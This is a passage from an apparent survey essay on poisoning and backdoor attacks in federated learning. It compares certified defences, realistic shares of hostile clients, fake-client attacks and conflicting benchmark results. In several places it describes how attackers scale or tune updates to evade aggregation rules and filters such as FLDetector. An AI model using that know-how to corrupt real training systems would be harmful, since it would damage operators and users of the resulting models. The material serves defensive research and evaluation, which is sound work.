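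For MNIST, Cao and colleagues trained 500 models, each on ten of 1,000 clients. Certified accuracy was 88% with 20 hostile clients and reached zero at 61. It reached zero because even a unanimous vote of only 500 models is too little evidence about all possible groups of ten to certify a prediction at that level, which does not mean that 61 hostile clients could ruin every prediction. If a model were trained on every possible group of ten, a unanimous vote would be safe against up to 66 hostile clients.

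When there is no attack, the vote that provides this guarantee is less accurate than a single model trained on all clients, because each voting model learns from little data. Larger groups improve accuracy but are more likely to include an attacker. Training 500 models on ten clients each also takes five times as much local training as training one model on every client in every round.

Cao and colleagues prove that their certificate cannot be made stronger without assumptions about how the individual models train. *FLCert* (2022) proves the same for its version of voting over client groups. Without such assumptions, better certificates have to come from more decisive votes. *CARVY-FL* (2026) tries to make votes more decisive on non-IID data through anticlustering, which puts dissimilar clients together so that the groups resemble one another. It reports higher certified accuracy and better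 resistance to attacks than *FLCert*.

*CRFL* offers a different guarantee, against backdoors. During training, the server limits the size of the global model's parameters and adds random noise to them. To classify an input, it makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote of their predictions. The certificate gives each input a radius, and the prediction stays the same as long as the backdoor changes the training data by less than that radius. Unlike the certificate of Cao and colleagues, it does not hold for everything hostile clients might do. More noise gives a larger radius, but *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) found that it clearly lowers accuracy.

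### Harm outside the guarantees

A bound on average error barely constrains a backdoor. If the attacker targets one in 10,000 inputs, the model can get all of the targeted inputs wrong and lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Honest clients may have no such inputs, and then the gradient on their data can be zero while the backdoor works perfectly. Karimireddy and co-authors explicitly limit their results to overall accuracy.

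The certificate of Cao and colleagues can apply to an input with a backdoor trigger, but their certified accuracy of 88% was measured on ordinary images, so it does not show how often the certificate would cover inputs with triggers. The other 12% of the test images have no guaranteed correct answer, and an attacker who can choose the target would look among inputs like these.

The limit on hostile clients also has to hold in every round. Suppose that 20% of a very large population of phones is hostile and the server picks 20 phones at random per round. The chance that at least half of them are hostile is about 0.26% in a given round, but the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 rounds is about 93%. In such a round, the bound on the aggregation error does not apply. With 200 phones per round, at least half would practically never be hostile. The voting certificate avoids this particular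 problem because it counts hostile clients in the whole federation.

Even where the assumptions hold, the constants may be too large for the bounds to be useful. For trimmed mean with nine hostile clients out of 20, the training bound allows a squared gradient of $594\,G^2$, which an untrained model might already satisfy. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues compared their improved bound with the measured error on a small regression task. The bound followed the general shape of the error, but once more than a quarter of the clients were hostile, it exceeded the loss before training. They attribute this to the proof, not to the attacks.

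An attacker may also be unable to cause as much error as an upper bound allows. Someone who controls nine clients may not know the honest updates, and those updates may not be arranged in the way that permits the largest error. The lower bounds prove that some difficult cases exist, such as eleven clients that send 0 and nine that send 1, but they don't show that a typical federation resembles these cases.

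## Damage under the conditions of real deployments

In most of the tests of untargeted attacks described so far, about a fifth of the clients were hostile. Gboard, a phone keyboard, has roughly a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control about 250 million devices. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that no realistic attacker could do this, and they measure the damage at more plausible shares of hostile clients. Two of the four authors, Kairouz and Ramage, worked at Google, so they had a close view of production systems, but their employer had an interest in the answer.

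### Which attackers are realistic

They describe an attacker by objective, knowledge and capability. The objective covers whether the attacker wants to disrupt the service or introduce particular errors undetected, whether the errors should affect all inputs or only some, and whether the model must give a specific wrong answer. Knowledge covers whether the attacker can read the global model, and whether it has honest clients' data or only its own. Capability covers whether it can edit updates or only training data, and whether it acts once before training or repeatedly.

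For an untargeted attacker with only its own clients' data, this leaves eight combinations, and Shejwalkar and colleagues consider six invalid or impractical. An attacker who edits updates has broken into the device and can therefore read the model, which rules out model poisoning without access to the model. An attacker who can read the model would gain nothing by attacking only once or by changing only the data. Without that access, an attacker has nothing to adapt to between rounds. Of the two remaining attackers, one prepares poisoned data before training and never sees the model, and the other edits updates repeatedly and sees the model whenever the server picks a hostile client.

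This reasoning fits untargeted attacks better than backdoors. Zhang and colleagues' A3FL reads the global model but changes only the training data. This is one of the excluded combinations, yet A3FL reached high backdoor accuracy under norm bounding.

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could in practice compromise at most about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The second figure is lower because breaking into a phone is much harder than feeding it bad data. Both figures come from surveys and expert discussions, not from measurements of real attacks. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the training software. Those engineers could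 make money from stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware instead. An insider who could compromise 10% or more of clients would probably control the server as well.

At $25 per phone, 250 million phones would cost $6.25 billion, and 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, before any other expenses. But ceilings expressed as percentages are less convincing for smaller federations. With 100,000 clients, 0.01% is ten phones, which would cost $250, and $2,500 would buy ten times the supposed maximum.

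### Plain averaging at very low shares

According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, plain averaging was the only aggregation rule that real applications used. They tested it on non-IID data from FEMNIST, CIFAR-10, and Purchase, a set of shopping records. To get more clients from FEMNIST, they split each person's handwriting into ten parts. Hostile clients trained on large amounts of mislabelled data in the data poisoning attacks, and multiplied a harmful update by an enormous number, such as $10^{20}$, in the model poisoning attacks.

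The table gives main-task accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Clients | Drawn per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% hostile | Model poisoning, 0.01% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

These figures come from the paper's introduction and differ from those in its results section, where model poisoning lowers accuracy on FEMNIST by about 2 points instead of 10, and data poisoning lowers it by about 5 points instead of 2. The model poisoning figures for the other two datasets are also hard to interpret, since 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client and 0.01% of 5,000 is half a client.

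Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the small losses to the way the server selects clients. If 0.1% of clients are hostile and the server draws 50 per round, the chance that a round includes any of them is

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\% .$$

If 0.01% of clients are compromised, a training round has about a 0.5% chance of including an attacker. Most rounds therefore have no attackers, unlike in a test where 20% of the participants are hostile in every round.

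However, this protection depends on drawing few clients per round. Production systems may draw up to 5,000. At that size, 39% of rounds include a hostile client if 0.01% of all clients are hostile, and 99% do if 0.1% are. The study itself found that larger rounds made model poisoning more effective against plain averaging, because a single hostile update is enough to stop any further learning.

The study's measure of damage also leaves some of it out. It compares the model's best accuracy at any point in training, with and without the attack. Suppose three of FEMNIST's 34,000 clients are hostile, slightly less than 0.01%. Over 500 rounds of 50 clients, the server has an 89% chance of picking at least one hostile client, and an even chance of doing so within the first 160 rounds. From then on the model is useless, but the reported accuracy is the best from before the attack. The measure is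 not unreasonable, since a server that keeps old versions could still deploy that model, but the server could not continue training without removing the attacker or limiting the size of updates.

The claim that plain averaging is "highly robust" in production is therefore too strong for model poisoning. It is better supported for data poisoning, where a hostile client cannot choose its update freely. In these tests, the attackers used about 1,000 times as much data as an average client. When their data was limited to 100 times the average, data poisoning had a negligible effect even with 10% of clients hostile.

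### Robust rules against fitted attacks

With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, no attack within the practical limits reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point on any of the datasets. Even when 1% of clients were malicious, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings.

Weak or static attacks do not explain this result. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested earlier attacks by Baruch and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, and designed a stronger one. In their attack, the hostile client trains the global model to increase its error on clean data. The client scales its update to an ordinary length, then simulates the server's rule to find the most damaging scaling factor, as Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attacks do. Against norm bounding, the attacker knows the threshold and uses the full permitted length.

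They also tuned the data poisoning attacks to the aggregation rule. A client with a lot of mislabelled data produces a large update, which does the most harm under averaging, but Multi-Krum easily rejects it. Against Multi-Krum, the attacker therefore tried amounts between half and three times an average client's data and kept the most harmful. The attacker chose the wrong labels either by a fixed formula or by training its own model and picking the label to which that model gave the lowest probability.

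Norm bounding shows why fitting an attack to the defense gains so little when few clients are hostile. If each update's length is limited to $\tau$, one hostile client among 50 can move the average by at most $\tau/50$. If 0.1% of all clients are hostile, one is selected in about one round in 20, so the average push per round is at most 0.1% of $\tau$. With 5,000 clients per round, about five are hostile, and together they can also move the average by at most 0.1% of $\tau$. An attacker with 20% of the clients could push 200 times as hard. A better-designed update can get closer to the maximum push, but it cannot make up for having so few hostile clients.

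Small effects can accumulate, so the researchers also ran training for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients hostile, ten times their ceiling for model poisoning. Multi-Krum and trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm bounding lost less than 5 points. However, the attackers optimised each round separately, and the test did not include the later attacks that are planned across many rounds.

Norm bounding, the simple rule, did about as well as the more complicated ones. With 10% of clients malicious, trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm bounding on FEMNIST, and the two were almost equal on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, so its computation grows with the square of the number of clients in a round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this impractical for rounds of several thousand clients and recommend norm bounding as sufficient protection against untargeted poisoning.

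### Backdoors at low shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues study only untargeted attacks because these affect every user and can go unnoticed. An operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that 85% was possible. But the researchers acknowledge in the appendix that flipping labels can plant a backdoor (a targeted attack) despite state-of-the-art defences, even though it has no untargeted effect on an unprotected server.

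There is evidence that a backdoor can work within the ceiling of 0.01%. In the word-prediction test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, about eight users were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50%, although the server in that test did not limit the length of updates. *CARVY-FL* treats backdoors planted through scaled-up updates as its main threat because a few clients can cause many targeted errors without noticeably lowering ordinary accuracy.

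More recent backdoor papers often claim that the attacker needs very little, but they measure this in different ways. In *DOPA*, the attacker has a single client and few chances to take part. Without real data from other clients, the attacker simulates how training might proceed on several kinds of data, then designs a trigger that works in every simulation. This attacker is restricted in some respects, but in a federation of 100 clients, one client is 1% of the total, a hundred times the production study's ceiling for model poisoning. The server also picks that client about once every ten rounds, while a phone in a deployment of a billion might never be picked twice.

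*BackFed* (2025), a set of standard tests for backdoor attacks, assumes that the attacker controls 10% of all clients but knows neither the server's rule nor the other clients. Researchers can use its results to compare attacks, but the results provide little evidence about an attacker who controls one client in 10,000.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested untargeted attacks and backdoors on images, text and tabular data under more practical conditions. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong became unreliable, depended heavily on the dataset, or visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance. The paper concludes that idealised tests often overstate the risk, which extends the 2021 argument to backdoors. An attack that works on only some datasets is still a threat to operators with similar data, so the results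 do not show that backdoors are harmless in general.

Part of the difference comes from chance in client selection. Many earlier tests guaranteed a fixed number of hostile clients in every round. If the server draws 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to get at least four hostile clients in 99% of rounds. Chen and colleagues also calculate that an attack has only a 0.001% chance of lasting five consecutive rounds when the server draws a tenth of the clients, but this is the chance that one particular client is picked in all five rounds. If ten of the 100 clients are hostile, the chance that each of five consecutive rounds includes at least one hostile client is about 13%.

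In real deployments, the server also ignores phones that miss a round's deadline, so a malicious update that takes much more computing to produce may arrive too late. An attacker who needs that round's honest updates has to wait for the slowest honest client before starting. In Krauß and colleagues' test, the search for a good loss weight took about 20 times as long as ordinary training, which could be too slow to meet a deadline unless the attacker moved the work to a faster machine.

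Other researchers have drawn different conclusions from the 2021 findings. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, acknowledge suggestions that earlier work overstated the danger, but continue to study attackers who can see all clients' data. They call the attackers' real impact "still an open problem".

Because poisoning is weak when attackers control a realistic share of clients, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) study a different attack in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*. Their attacker joins as an ordinary client, uses its own copy of the model to design misleading inputs, and gives these to other users after training. One client is enough, and no aggregation rule can stop the attack because the attacker does not need to send a bad update. Accuracy on the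 altered images fell below 1% for models not trained to resist such inputs.

The paper suggests that an attacker with one phone may have an easier way to cause errors than corrupting the training of a shared model. It does not test poisoning, so it is not evidence that poisoning works when attackers control a small share of clients. Its federations had 10 or 100 clients, with at least 80% taking part in every round, so they were no closer to a phone network than the experiments it criticises.

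### Fake clients and compromised ones

The ceilings of 0.1% and 0.01% apply to compromised clients, which are genuine devices that an attacker has taken over or whose data the attacker can influence. An attacker might instead create fake clients, for instance by simulating many phones on one computer. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems prevent this, and argue that an operator who cannot prevent it should fix its security checks before deploying federated learning.

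Mozaffari and colleagues examined what happens if that assumption fails. They supposed that an attacker can rent a hijacked device, such as a router or traffic camera, for $1, and that one device in 100 runs the targeted application and holds real data. A fake client then costs $1 and a compromised one costs $100, because the attacker has to rent 100 devices to find it. These prices are illustrative assumptions, but a large difference between them is plausible.

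Fake clients have no real data from which to estimate honest updates. In the simplest attack, they push the global model towards one with random parameters. The researchers also designed a hybrid attack that compromises a few real clients and uses their pictures to train an image generator. The fake clients use the generated pictures to estimate honest updates, then use Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's method to fit their attack to the server's rule.

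The following results are for CIFAR-10 with median aggregation, 1,000 genuine clients at the start and a malicious share of 20%. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Hostile clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 3 compromised, 247 fake | $300 | 11.7% |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
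| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

With a single compromised client, the attacker did almost as much damage as with 200, at about an eightieth of the cost. That client had only one picture of an aeroplane and none from three of the ten classes, so very little real data was enough to fit the attack. The differences were smaller with norm bounding and a malicious share of 10%, where accuracy was 52.5% with fake clients only, 49.5% with one compromised client among them, and 41.7% with 100 compromised clients.

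The attack is cheap partly because the federation is small. To make up 20% of all clients, an attacker must add one fake client for every four genuine ones. That means 250 fake clients in a federation with 1,000 genuine ones, but 250 million in one with a billion. At the same price of $1 each, 250 million fake clients would cost $250 million, and they would be hard to hide. Mozaffari and colleagues tested no share of fake clients below 5%, and they accept that attackers cannot inject fake clients on a large scale into Gboard or Siri. They see the main danger in applications built on third-party software with weaker checks.

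Mouri and colleagues instead consider malware on real devices the more realistic way to control a large share of a federation, and they cite real cases of malware spreading silently. An infected phone keeps its owner's account and real data, so a check for simulated phones might not exclude it. But these cases do not show that anyone has used malware to control 20% of a federation, the share in their experiments.

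### Federations with few members

The arguments about sampling do not apply to a cross-silo federation. If ten hospitals train a model and all take part in every round, one hostile hospital makes up 10% of the participants each time, which is a thousand times the ceiling for model poisoning on phones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless consider model poisoning impractical here. The members have contracts with one another and employ professionals to maintain their software. An attacker would have to stay inside a bank's or hospital's systems for a long time and change how they work, which is harder than stealing data in a brief break-in. A member that attacked deliberately would risk legal action. This is a reasonable argument about how often such attacks will happen, although an insider at a member organisation might not have to break in. The researchers did not measure how much damage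 an attack would do.

The data poisoning tests used 50 organisations that each collect data from many people. Some of those people supplied mislabelled data, and they were either spread evenly across the organisations or concentrated in a few. Neither arrangement had a noticeable effect, even with plain averaging, because there was far more clean data than poisoned data.

The same distinction helps in judging the tests by Krauß and Dmitrienko, in which nine of 20 clients were hostile. If the clients were organisations, nine of them would have to collude or fall under one attacker's control. A defence that fails these tests could still be adequate for 20 hospitals if only one or two are likely to turn hostile.

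### What operators can see and check

Krum, trimmed mean and filters such as MESAS need each client's update. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two generations of Google's system for Gboard, neither of which lets the operator see individual contributions.

In the older system, phones computed their own updates and sent them under secure aggregation, which rules out any defence that compares clients' updates. Even norm bounding is difficult, because the server cannot measure the length of an update it cannot see. A client can shorten its own update before sending it, but a hostile client in control of its software would skip this step unless the protocol required proof that its update was within the limit. The favourable results for robust rules therefore do not automatically apply to such a system.

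In the newer system, which Google now uses to train Gboard models, a phone encrypts its training data and uploads it to the server, where only a trusted execution environment can decrypt it. Before uploading, the phone checks a public log that lists which programs may process the data. The operator never sees the raw data, only the results that these programs release.

Because phones no longer compute updates, an attacker who controls one cannot send the server an arbitrary vector, scale an update or tune one to pass a filter. The attacker can still upload invented or mislabelled text, which makes data poisoning the main remaining threat from clients. Phones upload their data before training begins, so the attacker cannot respond to the global model from round to round within that run, but could still learn from the finished model and prepare different data for the next run.

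The system also offers differential privacy, a guarantee that the finished model reveals little about any one person's data. Training methods usually achieve this by limiting each client's influence and adding random noise, which resembles norm bounding and should restrict poisoning as well. The program in the protected environment can process each person's data, so it could in principle run a filter without showing the data to the operator.

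Both designs give a single phone few opportunities to contribute. The older system allowed each client at most one contribution per set period, for example 144 hours, and the newer one can spread a client's contributions as far apart as the data allow. An attacker would need many phones to contribute more often.

Other companies have protected different parts of the process. According to Daly and colleagues, Meta's Papaya system computes updates on phones and combines them in protected server hardware. Intel's OpenFL can also use protected hardware on the clients to check which code they ran. This guards against model poisoning but not false training data. Daly and colleagues also note that current protected hardware has known security limitations.

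Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms and simulators for federated learning, of which only three offer robust rules such as Krum or Bulyan. Seven of the nine industrial ones support secure aggregation, homomorphic encryption (which allows calculations on encrypted data) or secure multi-party computation (which lets several parties calculate a result without revealing their inputs). Any of these can hide individual updates. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a server could notice a greatly enlarged update, because more than half of the nine lack secure aggregation specifically. The two with none of these protections, from Google and Microsoft, are simulators rather than systems for real deployments. The list also does not show which features operators have switched on.

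The log in Google's new system lets a phone verify the server's programs, but it does not prove to the server that the data come from a real user. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention that a botnet would have to evade SafetyNet, then Android's service for checking whether a device was genuine and unmodified. This shows that such checks existed, but not how the training server used them or how many fake clients got through. The ceilings for phone federations depend heavily on how well these checks work.

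### Recorded incidents

Documented attacks on deployed systems would be better evidence than assumptions about an attacker's budget. According to its abstract, *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, by Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, presents examples from healthcare, finance, connected devices and autonomous vehicles, each drawn from documented incidents, academic research or industry reports. The abstract does not name an affected system, and a case drawn from academic research may be a laboratory experiment.

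A single web query found no report of an attacker poisoning a named federated learning system in operation. The query did not cover news archives or AI incident databases, so it is weak evidence that no such case is on record.

Even a thorough search could miss successful attacks. A model that has lost a few points of accuracy to poisoning looks much like one that has reached its natural limit, and a backdoor does not show up in ordinary accuracy measurements. Where secure aggregation hides clients' updates, an operator that suspects poisoning cannot trace it to a client. Companies may also have little reason to publish attacks they detected and stopped.

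## Why published results do not yield one estimate of the threat

There are no recorded incidents, so estimates of the threat have to come from experiments, and these disagree widely even about a single attack. The benchmark *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran the attack A Little Is Enough on CIFAR-10 against 17 defences. Accuracy averaged 70.1%, compared with 71.2% without an attack. When Ergisi and colleagues tested PRODIGY, also on CIFAR-10, the same attack reduced accuracy under several robust rules to 10%, which is random guessing.

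Part of the gap probably comes from $z$, the number of standard deviations by which the attack shifts each parameter. Zhang and colleagues calculated $z$ with Baruch and colleagues' formula, and they attribute the attack's weak result to the small values the formula gave. Ergisi and colleagues tried a series of values and kept the one that moved the server's result furthest from the honest average.

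The rest of the set-up matters as much. The table shows Ergisi and colleagues' accuracy figures, in percent, for the median combined with nearest neighbour mixing. Three of the ten clients were hostile throughout.

| Local steps per round | Momentum | IID, no attack | IID, attack | Non-IID, no attack | Non-IID, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 78.5 | 10.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Yes | 78.1 | 51.9 | 57.9 | 10.3 |
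| 10 | No | 85.4 | 57.8 | 77.1 | 11.7 |
| 10 | Yes | 85.2 | 80.6 | 76.9 | 15.9 |

With IID data, the attack does between 5 and 69 points of damage, depending only on how the clients train. A paper that reported just the IID result in the last row could reasonably call the defence robust, but the same defence fails in every row on strongly non-IID data.

### Malicious share, client numbers and participation

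A larger share of malicious clients usually raises the measured threat. Zhang and colleagues varied the number on MNIST from 5 to 24 of 50 clients. Accuracy fell by a further 15% under Gaussian noise, 31% under Fang and colleagues' attack and 35% under sign flipping. The share also affects how defences compare, since accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum but only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. The highest setting was one more than the 23 malicious clients out of 50 that Krum's guarantee covers.

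Attack success does not always rise steadily with the share of hostile clients. Chen and colleagues tested backdoors with 1% to 10% of clients hostile, and some attacks became weaker as that share grew. A result measured at a single share can therefore be unusually good or bad for the attacker.

The number of clients seems to matter little if the hostile share stays the same. Ergisi and colleagues kept 20% of clients hostile and raised the total from 10 to 50. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, trimmed mean with mixing reached between 35% and 46% accuracy, with no clear trend as the total grew. Small federations lead to overestimates of the threat mainly because they cannot represent hostile shares as low as the production study's upper limits.

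The effect of client participation is less obvious. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are hostile and the server draws ten at random each round. On average, one of the ten is hostile, the same 10% share as when all clients take part. A test that guarantees four hostile clients per round raises the share to 40%, and the larger share inflates the threat more than the fixed schedule does.

Random selection also makes the share of hostile clients vary from round to round. In this example, about 33% of rounds have no hostile client, which gives honest training time to weaken a backdoor. About 6% have three or more, enough in some cases to break a rule that relies on a limit on hostile clients. Random participation may therefore lower the measured threat to plain averaging and raise it for some robust rules.

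### Data and the length of training

*On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, a 2023 paper by Khan and co-authors, examined how test design can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Decoding FL Defenses* extends that work with new experiments and a survey of 50 defence papers. About half of the surveyed papers used IID data, which makes hostile updates easier to spot.

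Even the label "non-IID" covers very different tests. *Decoding FL Defenses* compared two common ways of dividing Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, among 100 clients, 20 of them hostile. The method Fang and colleagues used puts clients in groups whose members have similar data. With the most uneven split of this kind, their attack lowered accuracy under trimmed mean from 84% to 75%. The other method draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, so clients differ individually, and some hold far more data than others. With this split, the same attack lowered accuracy from 86% to 59%, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack lowered it to 51%. Real federated datasets look more like the second split.

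Uneven (non-IID) data help some attacks but not others. In one of Zhang and colleagues' MNIST settings, average accuracy under the Min-Max attack was 87.2% with IID data and 27.6% with non-IID data. Gaussian noise did more harm with IID data, where accuracy was 58.0%, than with non-IID data, where it was 66.2%.

The choice of dataset can also change how serious an attack appears. *Decoding FL Defenses* reports that, with trimmed mean and federated averaging, Fang and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy by at most 2 points on MNIST but by up to 50 on CIFAR-10. The paper calls MNIST intrinsically robust and objects that about 30% of the surveyed work relies on it alone. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern: Min-Sum lowered accuracy by 38 points on MNIST, averaged over their defences and settings, and by less than 6 on CIFAR-10. They used a different model for each dataset, so their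 comparison cannot isolate the dataset's effect, but it does show that MNIST is not always the more robust of the two.

Longer training gives an attacker more rounds to do damage. About 40% of the surveyed papers use FedSGD, in which clients take only one training step per round, so the model needs many more rounds. An earlier study trained on MNIST this way for 2,000 rounds, and the attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. *Decoding FL Defenses* used federated averaging instead and reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the attack lowered this only to 96%. It also changed other training settings, so the shorter schedule may not explain the whole difference.

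Backdoor results also depend on when the attack happens. An attack in the last rounds, like A3FL's, leaves honest clients no time to erase the backdoor before the researchers measure it, so the measured threat is higher than for an attack that stops early.

### Knowledge and the threshold for success

An attacker who knows the defence generally does more harm, so the measured threat is smaller in tests that withhold this knowledge. *Decoding FL Defenses* shows this with FLDetector. This defence predicts each client's next update from its previous one and the movement of the global model, then removes clients whose actual updates differ too much from the prediction.

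The researchers designed an attack for the FLDetector filter. Each hostile client sends the update that FLDetector predicts, plus a harmful offset about as long as the average prediction error. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, FLDetector had caught every hostile client under an unadapted attack, even with slight noise in the data. The adapted attack got some hostile clients past the filter in all but one combination of dataset, training method and share of hostile clients. On FEMNIST, FLDetector missed every hostile client under both attacks, which is evidence against the filter but doesn't show whether adapting the attack helps.

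The same attack can count as a success or a failure depending on how success is defined. In Krauß and Dmitrienko's default test, the attack reached 44.1% backdoor accuracy with trimmed mean as the defense, which counts as a failure under their 60% threshold. An attacker who can try five different inputs might still consider it a success, since at least one would work about 95% of the time if the outcomes were independent.

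Chen and colleagues object to measuring backdoor accuracy only in the last round, because it can swing widely. They average it over the last 10% of rounds. If a backdoor's accuracy alternates between 20% and 95% and training ends at 95%, the attack passes the 60% threshold in the last round but fails on the average of 57.5%. The average is a fairer summary of the attack's reliability, but an attacker who needs the backdoor only in the released model may care more about the last round.

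### What the 2025 benchmark compared

A common test bed should remove many of these differences. Zhang and colleagues built the broadest one so far, covering 2,040 combinations of 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training methods, and IID or non-IID data. All clients took part in every round.

Eight of the attacks are untargeted:

- Gaussian noise and sign flipping;
- A Little Is Enough, Min-Max, Min-Sum and Fang and colleagues' attack;
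- the mimic attack;
- inner product manipulation, which sends a reversed version of the honest average.

The other seven attacks aim to cause particular errors. Four of them are label flipping, an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger, a backdoor whose trigger the hostile clients split among themselves, and model replacement with the weighted loss. Of the remaining three, one alternates between optimising its update for harm and for stealth, one poisons rare inputs, and one hides the backdoor in parameters that honest clients seldom change.

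The table gives the averages, in percent, for plain averaging and eight of the defences. The accuracy columns cover the untargeted attacks, and higher values are better for the server. The success columns cover the targeted attacks, and lower values are better.

| Server's rule | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Targeted success, MNIST | Targeted success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
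| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Norm bounding | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |

The best defence depends on the attacker's goal. FLTrust performs best against untargeted attacks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-10 targeted attacks succeed far more often against it than against Krum. Krum, however, does worse than plain averaging against untargeted attacks on MNIST.

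Krum's 9.0% is also far below the 83.5% backdoor accuracy in Krauß and Dmitrienko's default test, although both used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18. The 9.0% is an average of seven attacks over four settings, while the 83.5% comes from a single round in which nearly half the clients were hostile and Krum happened to choose one of them. Neither figure is wrong, but their average would not describe any real situation.

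Zhang and colleagues conclude that Gaussian noise, sign flipping and Fang and colleagues' attack are the most effective untargeted attacks overall, but *Decoding FL Defenses* counts noise and sign flipping among the naive attacks that make defences look robust. Averaging accuracy across defences explains at least part of this conflict. Suppose noise leaves 10% accuracy under one defence and 95% under another, while a fitted attack leaves 60% under both. Noise appears stronger because its average is lower, at 52.5%. But a server facing noise would use the second defence and keep 95% accuracy, whereas the fitted attack would hold it to 60% under either defence.

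The benchmark includes attacks that evade detection but does not adapt them to each defence. It uses the Krum version of Fang and colleagues' attack throughout, so the attack matches the server's rule only when that rule is Krum or a close relative. The weighted loss targets cosine distance regardless of what the server measures. Min-Max and Min-Sum adapt to the honest updates but not to the server's rule. Zhang and colleagues list attacks that learn from feedback as an emerging category but do not test one. The benchmark's averages therefore measure how well defences perform against a fixed collection of attacks, and an attacker who had read the defence's code could do more damage.

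### A 2026 benchmark with more realistic conditions

Chen and colleagues address a different weakness, the gap between simulations and deployments. They simulated 100 clients, drawing ten per round, and compared idealised conditions with ones where clients differ in data, computing power and connections.

Six backdoor attacks looked almost uniformly strong under the idealised conditions, but under the practical conditions their results depended on the dataset. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, the attack that poisons rare inputs stayed effective, while three others were much weaker at every share of malicious clients. On the shopping records, the split-trigger backdoor reached high backdoor accuracy at one share of malicious clients, but main-task accuracy collapsed at that share, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets.

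The comparison does not show why the attacks became less dependable, because the researchers changed all three kinds of difference between clients at the same time. Their objections to fixed attack schedules rest on calculations, not a separate experiment. They also exclude scaled-up updates as impractical. If they applied this exclusion to model replacement, its poor results are to be expected, because that attack depends on scaling.

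The server used plain averaging in every run, so the preprint provides no evidence about evading a defence. It is also unfinished and omits its results for untargeted attacks. It complements the 2025 benchmark, but neither tested a defended system under practical conditions, so researchers cannot combine the two into a forecast for such a system.

### The attacker stated and the attacker tested

Papers often describe a very powerful attacker and then test a much weaker one. *Decoding FL Defenses* reports that about 40% of the 50 papers it surveyed relied on simple attacks such as random noise, label flipping or sign flipping. PRODIGY is more careful, but it shows that this gap can remain even when researchers tune their attacks. As a single example, it may not represent recent papers.

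Ergisi and colleagues assume what they call the strongest adversarial model, in which hostile clients make up less than half of the total, know the aggregation rule, see every honest update and plan together. They tested A Little Is Enough, sign flipping, label flipping and an attack that sends the honest average reversed and rescaled. They searched for the most damaging strength of the first and last attacks, so the tests included some adaptation to the server's rule.

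The search could not help against PRODIGY itself. With $f$ hostile clients, PRODIGY takes each update together with its $f-1$ nearest neighbours and computes

$$s_d = \frac{\sigma}{\lVert \mu \rVert} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of this small group and $\sigma$ is its spread. It multiplies $s_d$ by a second score, which rewards closeness to the other clients, and discards the $f$ updates with the lowest products. In both tuned attacks, all hostile clients send the same vector. Their group has no spread, so $s_d$ is zero, the product is zero, and PRODIGY discards them at any strength.

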